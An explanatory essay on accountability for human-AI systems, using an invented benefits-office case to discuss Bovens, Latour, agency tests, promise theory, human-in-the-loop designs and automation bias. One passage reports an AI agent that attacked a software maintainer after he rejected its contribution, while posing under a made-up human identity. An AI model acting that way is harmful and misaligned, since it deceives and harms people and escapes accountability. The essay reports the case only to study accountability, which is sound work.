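# Accountability for combined human-AI systems: when to treat one as a single agent and when to open it

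## What a composite human-AI system is and what accountability requires

A composite human-AI system consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that together produce a decision or an action. Examples are a radiologist who reads scans with a detection program and a loan officer who works from a model's credit score. When such a system gets something wrong, an outside party such as a court, regulator or auditor has to decide whether to judge it as one unit, by its inputs and outputs, or to examine what the person did, what the software did and which rules governed the two. The choice affects who pays, whether the arrangement may continue, what changes afterwards and who takes the blame, and the same approach may not suit all of these questions.

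### The benefits office

At a public office that decides claims for income support, a claimant fills in a form and uploads her wage slips. A model works out her income from the slips, compares it with the legal limit, and recommends granting or refusing the claim. A caseworker sees the recommendation next to the file and decides. The model and the caseworker together are the composite system in this example. The model cannot grant a claim, and the caseworker would probably read the file differently without the recommendation.

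Four other parties are involved besides the model and the caseworker. The provider is the firm that supplied the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, in this case the benefits agency. A manager at the agency decides how many files a caseworker must close in a day and how much paperwork a caseworker must complete to depart from a recommendation. The claimant is the affected person, and she also supplies part of the input. Deciding which of these parties to count as part of the system is partly a matter of judgement. The manager handles no individual claims, but her quota affects all of them, so an inquiry that examines only the model and the caseworker can miss the factor that mattered most.

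Now suppose the claimant uploads her May wage slip twice. The model counts both, calculates an income above the limit, and recommends refusal. The caseworker has forty files to close that day and confirms the refusal. The claimant's real income entitled her to the money, and without it she falls behind on her rent.

The case is invented but plausible. American states now give AI some of the time-consuming work of checking and rechecking eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), and a discrepancy as small as slightly misreported income can push people out of programmes they qualify for. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe uses that range from data entry to eligibility decisions and the allocation of care, with harms that range from ruined credit to preventable death. (De Liban is also involved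 in this debate as a litigant. Axios reports that he successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that determined home-care benefits under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.) The research project AUTO-WELF (2025) covers both semi-automated and fully automated welfare systems, but a system is not composite if no person takes part in the decision.

### An actor and a forum

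Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Usually the actor first informs the forum, then the two debate, and finally the forum judges. This definition is narrower than the usage in political talk, where "accountability" covers almost anything good about an institution, and it lets an outsider establish whether accountability exists in a given case.

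Scholars disagree about the last clause of the definition, on consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough for accountability, but Bovens argues that without at least the possibility of consequences, the actor is only volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" because an ombudsman, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone, may still be very effective in obtaining redress. Transparency alone is therefore not enough. The benefits agency is not accountable if it puts its model's documentation on a website but nobody has the standing to question the agency about it.

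The refused claim could come before any of the five kinds of forum that Bovens describes. A tribunal would ask whether the refusal was lawful. An audit office might ask whether the scheme spends public money well, and a parliamentary committee might ask whether the minister should have bought the model. A professional body could examine the caseworker's conduct. A claimants' charity could demand an explanation, though Bovens notes that such groups often lack the power to judge and sanction. These bodies want different information and apply different standards, so an agency can satisfy one while failing another, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

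A forum has the reverse difficulty, the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider can hardly tell whom to call. Bovens sets out four ways to cope:

- treat the organisation itself as the actor;
- call the person at the top, who answers for everyone below;
- pick any member and make that member answer for the whole;
- judge each individual on his or her own contribution.

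Courts and administrative bodies often hold the organisation accountable, because they then need not establish which official did what. But Bovens finds individual accountability far more morally adequate when punishment is at stake. His example is the medical disciplinary tribunal, which tries to establish how far an individual physician's performance met professional standards.

Bovens was writing about the European Union, and his actors are officials and agencies. Whether software could fill the role is a newer dispute. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that it cannot, because nobody can sue or imprison an AI system and it feels no remorse. They add that some arrangements leave no actor who could answer. In their example, an agent run with the open-source program OpenClaw attacked a software maintainer after he rejected its contribution. The agent used a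 made-up human identity, and its operator remained unidentifiable. The researchers studied the case by applying their own list of twenty questions to three public documents, so it shows that the problem can occur but gives little evidence of how common it is.

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, are more hopeful. They want software agents that can give an account, respond to follow-up questions and change their behaviour as a result. In their fictional earthquake-relief scenario, a supply robot explains to a human operator why a delivery ran late, and the operator rewrites the rule that the robot had followed. This covers informing and debating fairly well, but the only consequence is a change of settings, which does not penalise the robot. When several drones break down later, the inquiry traces the problem to the operator, who had postponed their maintenance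 without consulting a technician. A model may well supply part of an account, but the duty to give one stays with people and organisations. In the benefits office, the agency can at least bear that duty.

### Cause, fault and liability

The wage-slip case also helps to distinguish accountability from related concepts, of which causation is the broadest. The claimant's double upload was one cause of the refusal, yet nobody would summon her before an audit committee to justify it. Cranefield and Oren repeat a milder example from the public-administration scholar Dubnick, in which a bus passenger leaves a seat free and two strangers meet there and eventually marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage but is accountable to no one for it. People can also be accountable for things they did not cause. Under the British system of ministerial responsibility, a minister answers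 to parliament for refusals that she never saw.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which depends on what they knew and could have done. The caseworker signed the refusal, but whether she was at fault depends partly on whether handling forty files a day left her time to open the wage slips. Legal liability is separate and depends on rules that attach payments or penalties to conduct. The law may require the agency to pay the arrears even if no one in it did anything blameworthy.

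In practice the notions overlap, because a forum often cannot judge an account without some investigation. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who includes establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility as part of accountability. How much of this work a forum has to do depends on how far into the system it needs to look.

### Closed assessment and opening

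Closed assessment means judging a composite system only by its inputs, outputs and results. An auditor of the benefits office could sample a thousand finished files, work out what the law required in each and count the mistakes. She would not need to know which refusals the model had recommended, or how often the caseworkers disagreed with it.

Opening a system means examining what each person, AI component and rule inside it contributed. To open the refused claim, the auditor would retrieve the model's recommendation, find the duplicate slip, check how long the caseworker had the file on screen and read the manager's quota. This involves more than explaining the model. *Unblackboxing How Sociotemporalities Inform AI Accountability* (2025) recounts that early efforts at AI accountability often treated transparency as a technical fix, which sociologists found too narrow because it left out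 the social and political relations around the technology. An auditor who inspected only the code would discover that the model has no check for duplicates, but she would miss the quota.

Most of the time nobody examines the parts of a composite system, and this is mostly sensible. The sociologists of technology Bijker and Law observe that people who stopped to ask why their saucepans and refrigerators work would never get around to making the morning coffee. They say daily life demands "a tactical lack of curiosity", though they add that it has costs as well as benefits. In public administration, there are also too many decisions for any forum to examine the workings behind each one. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that American government agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined.

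### Blackboxing

Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science, used the term "blackboxing" for the habit of treating a working combination as one thing. When a machine runs well, people attend to its inputs and outputs and lose sight of what goes on between them. Latour set out much of the argument in the essay *On Technical Mediation* (1994) and developed it in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999). His example in the chapter is an overhead projector in a lecture. While it works, nobody notices it. When it fails, repairers gather to adjust a lens and tighten a bulb, and the audience discovers that the projector has parts, each with its own job. Each part is also a closed box that somebody could open. Once the repair succeeds, people treat the projector as one thing again.

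Actor-network theory, which Latour helped found, describes societies, organisations and machines as networks of human and non-human elements. In *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*, Law (1992) gives the theory's explanation of why people stop noticing these networks. When a network acts as a single block, observers see only the action and its seemingly simple author. Law calls this punctualisation and stresses that it is precarious. For example, a small trader saw the bank BCCI as a place to deposit money, but fraud investigators later saw it as a network of questionable transactions.

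For human-AI systems the most suggestive part of Latour's chapter concerns a gun. One side in the American debate says that guns kill people, the other that people do. Latour rejects both. A man who picks up a gun forms a composite agent with it, and the composite may acquire a goal that the man did not have before: he wanted only to hurt someone, and now he wants to kill. Something similar could hold for a caseworker with a recommendation on the screen, who might refuse a claim that she would have granted had she read the file cold. (Whether the pair would pass formal tests of agency is a separate matter.)

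Latour writes that responsibility for action must be shared among all the elements involved, human or not. A tribunal that followed this would place part of the duty to explain an action on things that cannot explain it. John Law, more cautiously, calls the denial of any fundamental difference between people and objects "an analytical stance, not an ethical position". On that reading, actor-network theory describes how a combination comes to be seen as a single actor, and leaves open who should explain its conduct.

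Everybody notices when a projector fails, because the screen goes dark, but a benefits office's wrongful refusal arrives in the same kind of letter as a rightful one. Only the claimant is in a position to notice the error, and they may not know the rules well enough to object. The office can therefore fail for a long time and still look, from outside, like a single actor that works smoothly.

### Four purposes of an inquiry

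How far someone needs to look into a composite system depends largely on why they are asking. Cranefield and Oren adopt a list of remedies from work on public services: redress, sanctions, compensation and a guarantee that the failure will not recur. For composite systems, a slightly different grouping is more useful: compensation, permission to operate, learning and blame. Permission to operate has no direct counterpart among those remedies and is closer to control, which several of the scholars they survey regard as the main point of accountability.

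Compensation requires the least proof. The claimant needs to show that the refusal was wrong and that it caused her a loss. Her rent arrears are the same whether the error began with the model or the caseworker, and if the law makes the agency pay for wrong decisions regardless of fault, nobody has to find out which it was. Someone does have to find out if the law requires proof of fault, or if the agency, having paid, wants to recover the money from the provider.

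A regulator or minister who grants permission to operate is deciding whether the office should keep handling future claims in the same way. A good record over many files is strong evidence that it should, but that evidence weakens if the system or its work changes. According to Axios, Medicaid and the food-assistance programme SNAP will bring in stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027. An office with excellent figures under the old rules would then be doing a partly different job. Changing the model or halving the staff would raise the same doubt. Whoever grants permission can therefore rely mainly on results, but has to look inside the system at least far enough to know that it is still the same one.

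Learning requires much more than a count of errors, from which the agency can see that something is wrong but not how to fix it. It could add a check for duplicate slips, redesign the upload page or lower the quota, and two offices with the same error rate might need different remedies. In the earthquake scenario, a drone crashes because its battery check does not account for temperature, probably because a country with a warm climate had donated it. A tally of crashes would not have revealed that. Learning does not require a culprit, so an investigator can recommend a lower quota without deciding whether the manager was wrong to set the old one.

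Blame requires the deepest inquiry into the conduct of particular people. Bovens illustrates this with the secret accounts at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. He writes that it makes a substantial difference whether someone was the director who ordered the accounts, the head of finance who condoned the deposits or a statistician who merely processed data. A forum that wants to blame the caseworker must know what she saw, what she had time to check and what would have happened to her if she had overruled the model.

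When an inquiry tries both to learn from a failure and to assign blame, the two aims may interfere with each other. March and Olsen, whom Cranefield and Oren cite, noted that people who expect to answer for their decisions become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. If departing from a model's recommendation means extra paperwork and perhaps a hearing, a caseworker may conclude that agreeing is safer. The agency then loses disagreements it could have used to learn where the model goes wrong.

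## When people and machines together behave as one agent

The caseworker and the software in the benefits office may well form what Latour calls a composite agent, but he offers no way to check. If the two behave like one agent, with something like beliefs and aims, closed assessment loses little by ignoring what goes on inside; otherwise it needs another justification. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, and the office passes some much more easily than others.

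### Beliefs, aims and the capacity to act

Christian List and Philip Pettit set out perhaps the best-known conditions for agency in *Group Agency* (2011), a book about whether organised groups can be agents. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes their definition. An agent has states that represent its surroundings and states that specify how it requires things to be. It can process both and intervene when the world fails to match the specification. These conditions are easy to meet, and List and Pettit's stock example of something that meets them is a simple robot.

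The benefits office also meets the conditions for being an agent. Its records represent the claimant's income, it aims to pay people who are entitled and refuse the rest, and it intervenes by sending money and letters. Even the wrongful refusal fits this pattern, because the office acted sensibly on false information about the claimant's income.

It is less clear that these states belong to the caseworker and the software jointly. The software holds the income figure, and a caseworker who confirms the recommendation may never form a belief about the claimant's income. Her own aim that afternoon may be to get through forty files. The office's procedure joins the two by having the software make a recommendation and the caseworker decide with a click. The philosopher Peter French made a similar point about companies. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026)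 summarises his argument that an organisation chart and a set of decision rules turn the acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation, which is therefore an agent itself.

Manuel Velasquez, French's main critic in Fourie's survey, replies that a group's actions always originate in its members. He says a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, because it has no mind. List argues instead that firms, courts and states really are agents, because social scientists have to represent them as pursuing goals to make sense of what they do. So even List's realism rests partly on how well the description explains behaviour, which one can try to measure.

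### Prediction as the test

In *The Intentional Stance*, Daniel Dennett argues that something counts as an agent if observers can reliably predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. Observers do this with people because it is much easier to predict behaviour from beliefs and preferences than from neurophysiology.

A welfare adviser who has never seen the office's software predicts most of its decisions correctly by assuming that the office wants to apply the income limit and believes the papers it receives. For the claimant with the duplicate slip, she wrongly predicts a grant. She could explain the error by saying that the office believed the claimant's income was higher than it was. That happens to be true in this case, but an observer who is free to invent beliefs after the event can make any decision look rational. A serious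 test has to fix the prediction beforehand. It should also cover what happens when somebody changes the conditions, because a description that fits last year's files may fail after such a change.

### The consistency condition

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalise this idea mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as one agent when a simpler model, with a single agent in place of the group, correctly predicts how the group behaves, including under interventions.

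They begin with a detailed model of the group. Its variables describe what happens in a particular case, such as the recommendation on one file and the decision on it. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule or policy that produces it. Examples are the software's way of turning slips into recommendations and the caseworker's habit of confirming them. An intervention changes one or more mechanisms, and the others may then adjust.

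A mechanism counts as an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Usually this means it adopts whichever policy gives the highest expected score, given what everyone else is doing. By this definition alone, everything would count as an agent, because even a stone maximises a score that is the same for all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a "non-trivial agent" only if its policy would differ in at least some other circumstances.

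Next comes the one-agent model, whose symbols carry a star. Two translations connect it to the detailed model. The first, $\tau$, converts detailed outcomes into coarse ones, and the second, $\omega$, converts interventions on the parts into interventions on the whole. The one-agent model is a valid summary if

$$\mathbb{P}_{S(\widetilde{\mathcal{M}};\,\widetilde{y})}\big(\tau(V)\big)=\mathbb{P}_{S(\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^{*};\,\omega(\widetilde{y}))}\big(V^{*}\big)$$

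for every intervention $\widetilde{y}$ that $\omega$ covers. $V$ stands for the detailed outcomes and $V^{*}$ for the coarse ones, while $S$ marks the state, or states, into which the mechanisms settle after the intervention. In words, there are two routes to a prediction. One can change something in the detailed system, let everybody adjust, and summarise the result. Or one can first describe the change in one-agent terms and then work out what the single agent would do. Both routes must lead to the same probabilities. They must also agree when nobody intervenes at all.

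### The actor and the critic

The worked example comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. An actor chooses an action, which affects the state of the world and so the reward. A critic predicts the reward for each possible action. The actor's score is the critic's prediction, and the critic's score is the accuracy of that prediction. Together they seem to pursue the reward, although neither has it as a goal.

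For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that action 0 leads to the good state with probability 0.1 and action 1 with probability 0.7. The good state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.2. An accurate critic predicts 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 for action 0 and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. If the two states' reward probabilities are swapped, the predictions become 0.83 and 0.41, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximised the reward would make the same choice as the actor in each case. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of the probabilities, so the one-agent model is valid and the agent in it maximises reward.

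The benefits office is structured similarly. The software's developers tuned it for accuracy, and the caseworker follows its recommendations because she wants decisions that will not come back to her. Together they may act like an official who aims at lawful decisions, even if neither part has that aim. But the one-agent model leaves out the critic, and the proof is valid only for the interventions $\omega$ covers, which do not include tampering with the critic. If someone corrupted the critic's predictions, the actor would start choosing badly and we could not rely on the one-agent model.

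It also assumes a critic that adjusts whenever the world does, and plenty of real software does not. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the translations, no non-trivial agent can emerge from parts whose policies stay fixed whatever changes elsewhere. An office with frozen software and a caseworker who confirms everything treats different files differently, but its way of treating them never changes, even if parliament changes the law. An outsider could predict it perfectly, and it would still not be an agent in this sense. Closed assessment might work very well on such an office, because it mostly requires that the office be predictable as a unit, not that it be an agent.

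A shared goal is no guarantee of agency either. In an example from the paper's appendix, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff: 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick 1 and 1. The pair can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone, so the one-agent model fails. Something similar could happen if caseworkers ignored the software's explanatory notes because they were useless, and the provider put no effort into the notes because nobody read them. Both would prefer lawful decisions. (The pair in the example does pass if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice.)

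### Five simulated countries

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is $aq - bq^2 - dQ^2$, where $q$ is the country's own pollution and $Q$ the world total, so citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and are harmed by the world total. The interventions reduce citizens' appetite for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The one-agent model replaces each country's population with a single decision-maker whose utility has the same form, and a neural network learns to translate changes in the citizens into changes in that decision-maker. The researchers trained the network on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 new ones.

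The study compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule (VCG), citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle preference. Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country.

| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
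|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG figure mainly confirms that the learning procedure works, because the mathematics guarantees a perfect one-agent model in that case. The median result is more informative because it has no such guarantee. Even so, the baseline is weak, because it always predicts the outcome that would occur without the intervention. Beating it shows that the one-agent model is better than ignoring the intervention, but not that it is better than an ordinary statistical forecast with no agents. In the random dictator result, part of the error probably comes from the random draw, which no single forecast could remove, whereas the consistency condition compares whole probability distributions.

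The paper presents its work as a proof of concept. It models citizens as equations and does not test a human-AI team. Still, the random dictator resembles offices that assign claims by chance to strict and lenient caseworkers. The outcome there depends heavily on which caseworker gets the claim, so a description of "what the office wants" will predict individual decisions badly.

### Running the test on the benefits office

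Suppose a researcher builds a one-agent model of the benefits office. In this model the office grants a claim if the documented income is below the limit, and it makes mistakes at some steady rate that depends on how careful it is. She fits the model to last year's decisions. Then she intervenes, using copies of closed files so that nobody's rent is at stake. She might:

- raise the income limit;
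- reverse the software's recommendation while leaving the papers untouched;
- give the same files to different caseworkers;
- cut the daily quota from forty files to twenty;
- drop the extra paperwork for departing from a recommendation.

Raising the income limit is an easy test for the one-agent model. Suppose 200 of the files have incomes between the old limit and the new one. The model predicts that the office will now grant nearly all of them, so it passes if the office grants 190. Next the researcher restores the papers, keeps the new limit, and makes the software recommend refusal on all 200. The model still predicts about 190 grants, because the papers and the law are the same. If the caseworkers now grant only 60, the model has failed.

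The consistency condition implies that two interventions with the same translation at the level of the whole office must produce the same spread of decisions. If the spreads differ greatly, the model fails. Swapping caseworkers should therefore make no difference if the translation treats them as interchangeable. Cutting the quota is harder to judge, because the researcher can translate it as "the office becomes more careful". Any other change that she translates as the same gain in care, such as adding a second reader, must then produce the same pattern of mistakes. If the office catches duplicate slips when the quota is cut but not when a second reader is added, "care" is the wrong summary of the two changes.

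No real office will match its one-agent model exactly, so she has to decide beforehand how much error to tolerate. Jørgensen and colleagues let that tolerance depend on the context. She should also compare her model with a plain statistical forecast, for the reason given above.

If the model fails on reversed recommendations, she can take that intervention off the list, just as the actor-critic example leaves out tampering with the critic. This is legitimate, but she can then claim only that the office behaves as one agent under changes in the law and in claimants' papers. Nobody knows how it behaves when the software goes wrong. That exception matters more to a forum worried about faulty software than anything the test covers.

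Someone has to interfere with the parts at least once to establish that it is safe to ignore them, and this requires inside access. An outsider can observe what happens when the law changes, and might submit test claims, but cannot reverse recommendations or reassign files.

### Promises within and promises without

Mark Burgess's promise theory starts from the parts of a system and builds upwards. He developed it for CFEngine, a program that lets computers in data centres maintain themselves. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026), he applies the word "agent" even to door handles. A promise, in his sense, is an intention that an agent signals to others, and the theory's basic rule is "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself."

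Burgess (2015), in *Spacetimes with Semantics (II)*, calls a composite a "super-agent". Interior promises hold its members together, and exterior promises go to the outside world. In his example of a water molecule, each atom promises only to be hydrogen or oxygen, and the three together promise to be water. An observer who can distinguish the atoms no longer sees a single promise. *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016) similarly treats a company as a super-agent that can keep promises no component could make.

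The benefits office fits this quite well, because it promises claimants a lawful decision, which neither the software nor the caseworker could promise alone. A provider that advertises "a person reviews every refusal" breaks the basic rule in a common way, by making a promise on behalf of caseworkers it does not employ. The manager can order the caseworkers to review everything, but Burgess calls this an imposition and considers impositions generally ineffective for getting cooperation. A caseworker with forty files to close may be unable to comply.

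Promise theory has no criterion for drawing the boundary well. Burgess says that an observer can choose to treat a collection as a single entity, with or without any promise from the parts. So the theory can describe closed assessment but gives no reason to trust it, whereas under the consistency condition an observer can at least be wrong.

Burgess's view of responsibility rests on his Downstream Principle, under which whoever receives a promise has the final power of decision, because they can refuse the offer or find another supplier. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) applies this principle to software agents built on language models. The agent is responsible for acting on the model's reply, which it could have rejected, and the owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. By analogy, the caseworker is responsible for accepting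 the recommendation, and the office is responsible for using the software.

The principle also applies to the claimant, though, who is downstream of everyone. Burgess ties causal responsibility to the freedom to obtain a service elsewhere, and she cannot get income support from a rival office, so on his own terms it would be hard to assign much responsibility to her. The same reasoning weakens the case against the caseworker if the caseworker had no time to work out the income herself. The principle works best between businesses that can switch suppliers, a situation very different from public benefits. Burgess also leaves moral responsibility outside the theory, as a human judgement that only norms or law can formalise, and he concedes that a chain of responsibility among many AI agents may have no unique end.

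### The relational objection

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another in particular situations, and that it makes no sense apart from accountability. On this view, the same entity can be an agent for one observer and not for another. They therefore reject the assumption behind the discussion so far, that agency belongs to some unit and the difficulty is finding out which one.

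They borrow a scheme from the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling behaviour, designing it for a purpose and foreseeing how others will react. Accountability covers the praise or blame that others attach to the behaviour, and the rights and duties they recognise. Both can be spread over many people and things. In the wrongful refusal, the caseworker controlled the final click, the provider designed the counting, and the manager was best placed to foresee what the quota would do, but people may blame only the caseworker. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on mixed teams, notes a similar imbalance in which the AI member may have no stakes or accountability, while the human often remains answerable.

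Timaite and Castelle worry about "agency washing", in which companies escape liability by presenting their products as agents in their own right. An office may be tempted to do the same with a composite of people and machines. If it says "the system decided", it attributes the decision to an agent that nobody can summon to answer for it.

Their evidence, a close reading of influential definitions of agency in AI research, supports their claim that researchers have mostly left accountability out, but it bears less on whether a purely predictive notion of agency is useful. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency. The two accounts can coexist as long as one is used to measure how well a description predicts behaviour and the other to study whom people hold accountable. They conflict when someone argues that because the office behaves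 as one agent, the office is the one to blame.

### Fit to bear responsibility

Dai reports that List and Pettit set three conditions beyond agency for holding an agent morally responsible. The agent must face a morally significant choice, have the understanding and access to evidence needed to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them.

Dai argues that AI systems' main shortcoming is how little they control. A language model may write "action A is better than action B" without being able to carry out A. It controls its own text, but that makes it answerable for very little. Adding a caseworker seems to supply the missing control, because she can approve the claim.

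The repair is only partial. Refusing someone the money for her rent is plainly a choice that matters. The caseworker understands the rules and can open the slips, so she and the software together formally meet the judgement condition. But forty files in an eight-hour day leave twelve minutes for each, and if reading the form and recording the decision take most of that, she has too little time left to use the evidence. The pair has some control, since it can decide this claim either way, but it cannot lower the quota or add a check for duplicate slips. The office as an organisation can lower the quota, demand the check from the provider, or stop using the software. So the unit that best satisfies List and Pettit's conditions is larger than the unit one would naturally test for predictability, and it includes the manager.

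Predictability and responsibility also don't always go together. The actor and critic satisfy the consistency condition perfectly, but nobody would blame them. The random-dictator country fails the practical test, but its neighbours would still hold it responsible for its pollution. They would be right to, because it could adopt a better voting rule. An office whose decisions depend on which caseworker gets the file is also responsible for them, and its unpredictability is, if anything, another reason to complain about it.

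The law can often avoid deciding whether an entity is really an agent. Fourie separates legal agency from moral agency and points out that legal personhood is a formal device, which is why a corporation can own property and be sued in its own name. Even Velasquez accepts that people can declare that an entity is to be treated as if it had intentions, and he notes that legal systems commonly do so. A tribunal can therefore order the office to pay the claimant's arrears without settling whether it is really an agent. A disciplinary body that wants to blame someone can't rely on the same device, because treating an entity as if it had intentions is a poor basis for condemning it.

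The predictive test is most useful for deciding whether to let the office operate, because that decision depends on what the office will do next year. If a one-agent model's predictions have held under a stated list of interventions, the model is good evidence about that until something happens that was not on the list.

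## How the human part makes these systems different from purely technical ones

Software can stay the same for years if nobody updates it, but a caseworker learns, gets tired and adjusts to the software she works with, so last year's test of the benefits office may no longer describe it. The office differs in five ways from one with no caseworker, in which the same model reads the wage slips and an ordinary program sends out the refusal.

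| Question | Office without a caseworker | Office with a caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Can an investigator replay the failure? | Yes. The stored version and the same slips produce the same refusal | No. The caseworker now knows how the case ended |
| Does each part keep its properties after installation? | Yes, until somebody changes it | The caseworker's attention and skill may change with use |
| Can the agency swap a part for another of the same kind? | Yes, for an exact copy | Only roughly, because two caseworkers may decide the same file differently |
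| What evidence does each part give? | Logs | Logs of her clicks, and her own testimony |
| Does the part have rights, and can it deserve blame? | No | Yes |

The middle column describes conventional software that somebody has looked after properly. Newer AI components fit it less well.

The caseworker can provide evidence that a log can't. A log may show that she had the file open for forty seconds, but only she can say whether she missed the second payslip for May or saw it and assumed that the claimant had two jobs. However, she gives her account after the event, perhaps with her job at stake, so an investigator can't treat it like a log.

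### Three arrangements of person and software

How easily an investigator can separate the caseworker's contribution from the model's depends on how the two exchange information. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements and matches each to a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. It starts from the oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source called an oracle a question, and continue with the answer. In a human-in-the-loop system, the oracle is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different final outputs. The person can also stop the program at any question, but that power alone does not make the question a real query.

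Trivial monitoring involves no real queries. If $x$ is the input and $m$ the program's calculation, the output is $m(x)$ unless the person stops it. An example is a route planner that offers one route, which the driver can take or ignore. Trivial monitoring corresponds to a total function, which gives an output for every input, here regardless of who is watching. The person's contribution is easy to isolate because she can only stop the program or let it finish.

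In an endpoint action, the program makes exactly one real query, and the person's answer is the final output. If $h$ is the person's way of answering, the output is $h(m(x))$. The route planner now lists several routes and the driver picks one. An endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the program turns the original problem into a single question for the oracle and adopts the answer unchanged. An investigator can compare the log entry for what the program showed with the entry for what the person chose.

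In involved interaction the program asks more than one real query, often with no limit fixed in advance, and each question can depend on earlier answers:

$$q_1=m_1(x),\quad a_1=h(q_1),\quad q_2=m_2(x,a_1),\quad a_2=h(q_2),\ \ldots$$

The driver says she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling and what she has to bring, and may eventually suggest the train. This exchange corresponds to a Turing reduction, which allows a program to consult its oracle repeatedly.

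Even a complete log may fail to show what the person contributed. Suppose a caseworker works through a claim with a chatbot and tells it in the third exchange to treat overtime as regular pay. In the ninth exchange, the chatbot recommends refusing the claim. To find out whether her instruction made the difference, an investigator has to know what would have happened without it. The chatbot might have asked other questions, and nobody knows how she would have answered them. Chiodo and colleagues call this an unavoidable trade-off, because the more a person can influence the computation, the better her chance of catching problems and the harder it becomes to attribute the result. They still prefer involved interaction where the stakes are high.

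They go too far, though, when they equate predicting a computation with explaining it afterwards. Nobody can predict a whole chess game, but a commentator with the list of moves can often point to the blunder. Similarly, someone reading a log can often find the exchange in which a wrong income figure entered the conversation. That may be enough to fix the system, even if it doesn't settle how to divide the blame.

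The formalism also treats $h$ as a fixed function, so the same question always gets the same answer, but a caseworker may answer it differently in the morning and in the afternoon. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that people are not abstract oracles. Twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one question with $2^{20}$ options, but nobody can choose sensibly from more than a million options.

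The benefits office is designed as an endpoint action, because the caseworker makes the final decision. But if she confirms whatever appears on the screen, the arrangement works more like trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues read the 2023 SCHUFA judgment this way. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score amounted to a solely automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it, even though the lender had a person in the loop. An auditor therefore has to look at what the caseworkers do, because a workflow diagram can't show which arrangement an office has.

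### What automation does to the people beside it

The worry that automation changes its supervisors is much older than current AI. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discussed operators of automated industrial processes. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible, then relies on the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill and the ability to diagnose a fault. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to keep correcting. These skills fade without use, so after years of monitoring, an expert can become something like a beginner and still have to act in an emergency. Switching from monitoring to control also takes time (Human Factors 101, *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020).

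The remaining work may also be harder. Inner Airmanship (2018), an aviation site, quotes Bainbridge's warning that the operator can end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not think how to automate. In the benefits office, the model handles ordinary wage slips, and the caseworker's judgement matters most for unusual ones, such as those of a seasonal worker whose employer pays in arrears, but she now has less daily practice in working out incomes herself.

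Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. It can begin as a reasonable way to save time. If the model gets 98 files in 100 right, a caseworker with forty files a day would find, on average, less than one mistake a day by checking them all, and every check that finds nothing gives her another reason to skip the next. The presence of AI may also change how people look at the evidence. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI to find polyps. In another experiment, doctors reading mammograms detected significantly less when they expected AI support.

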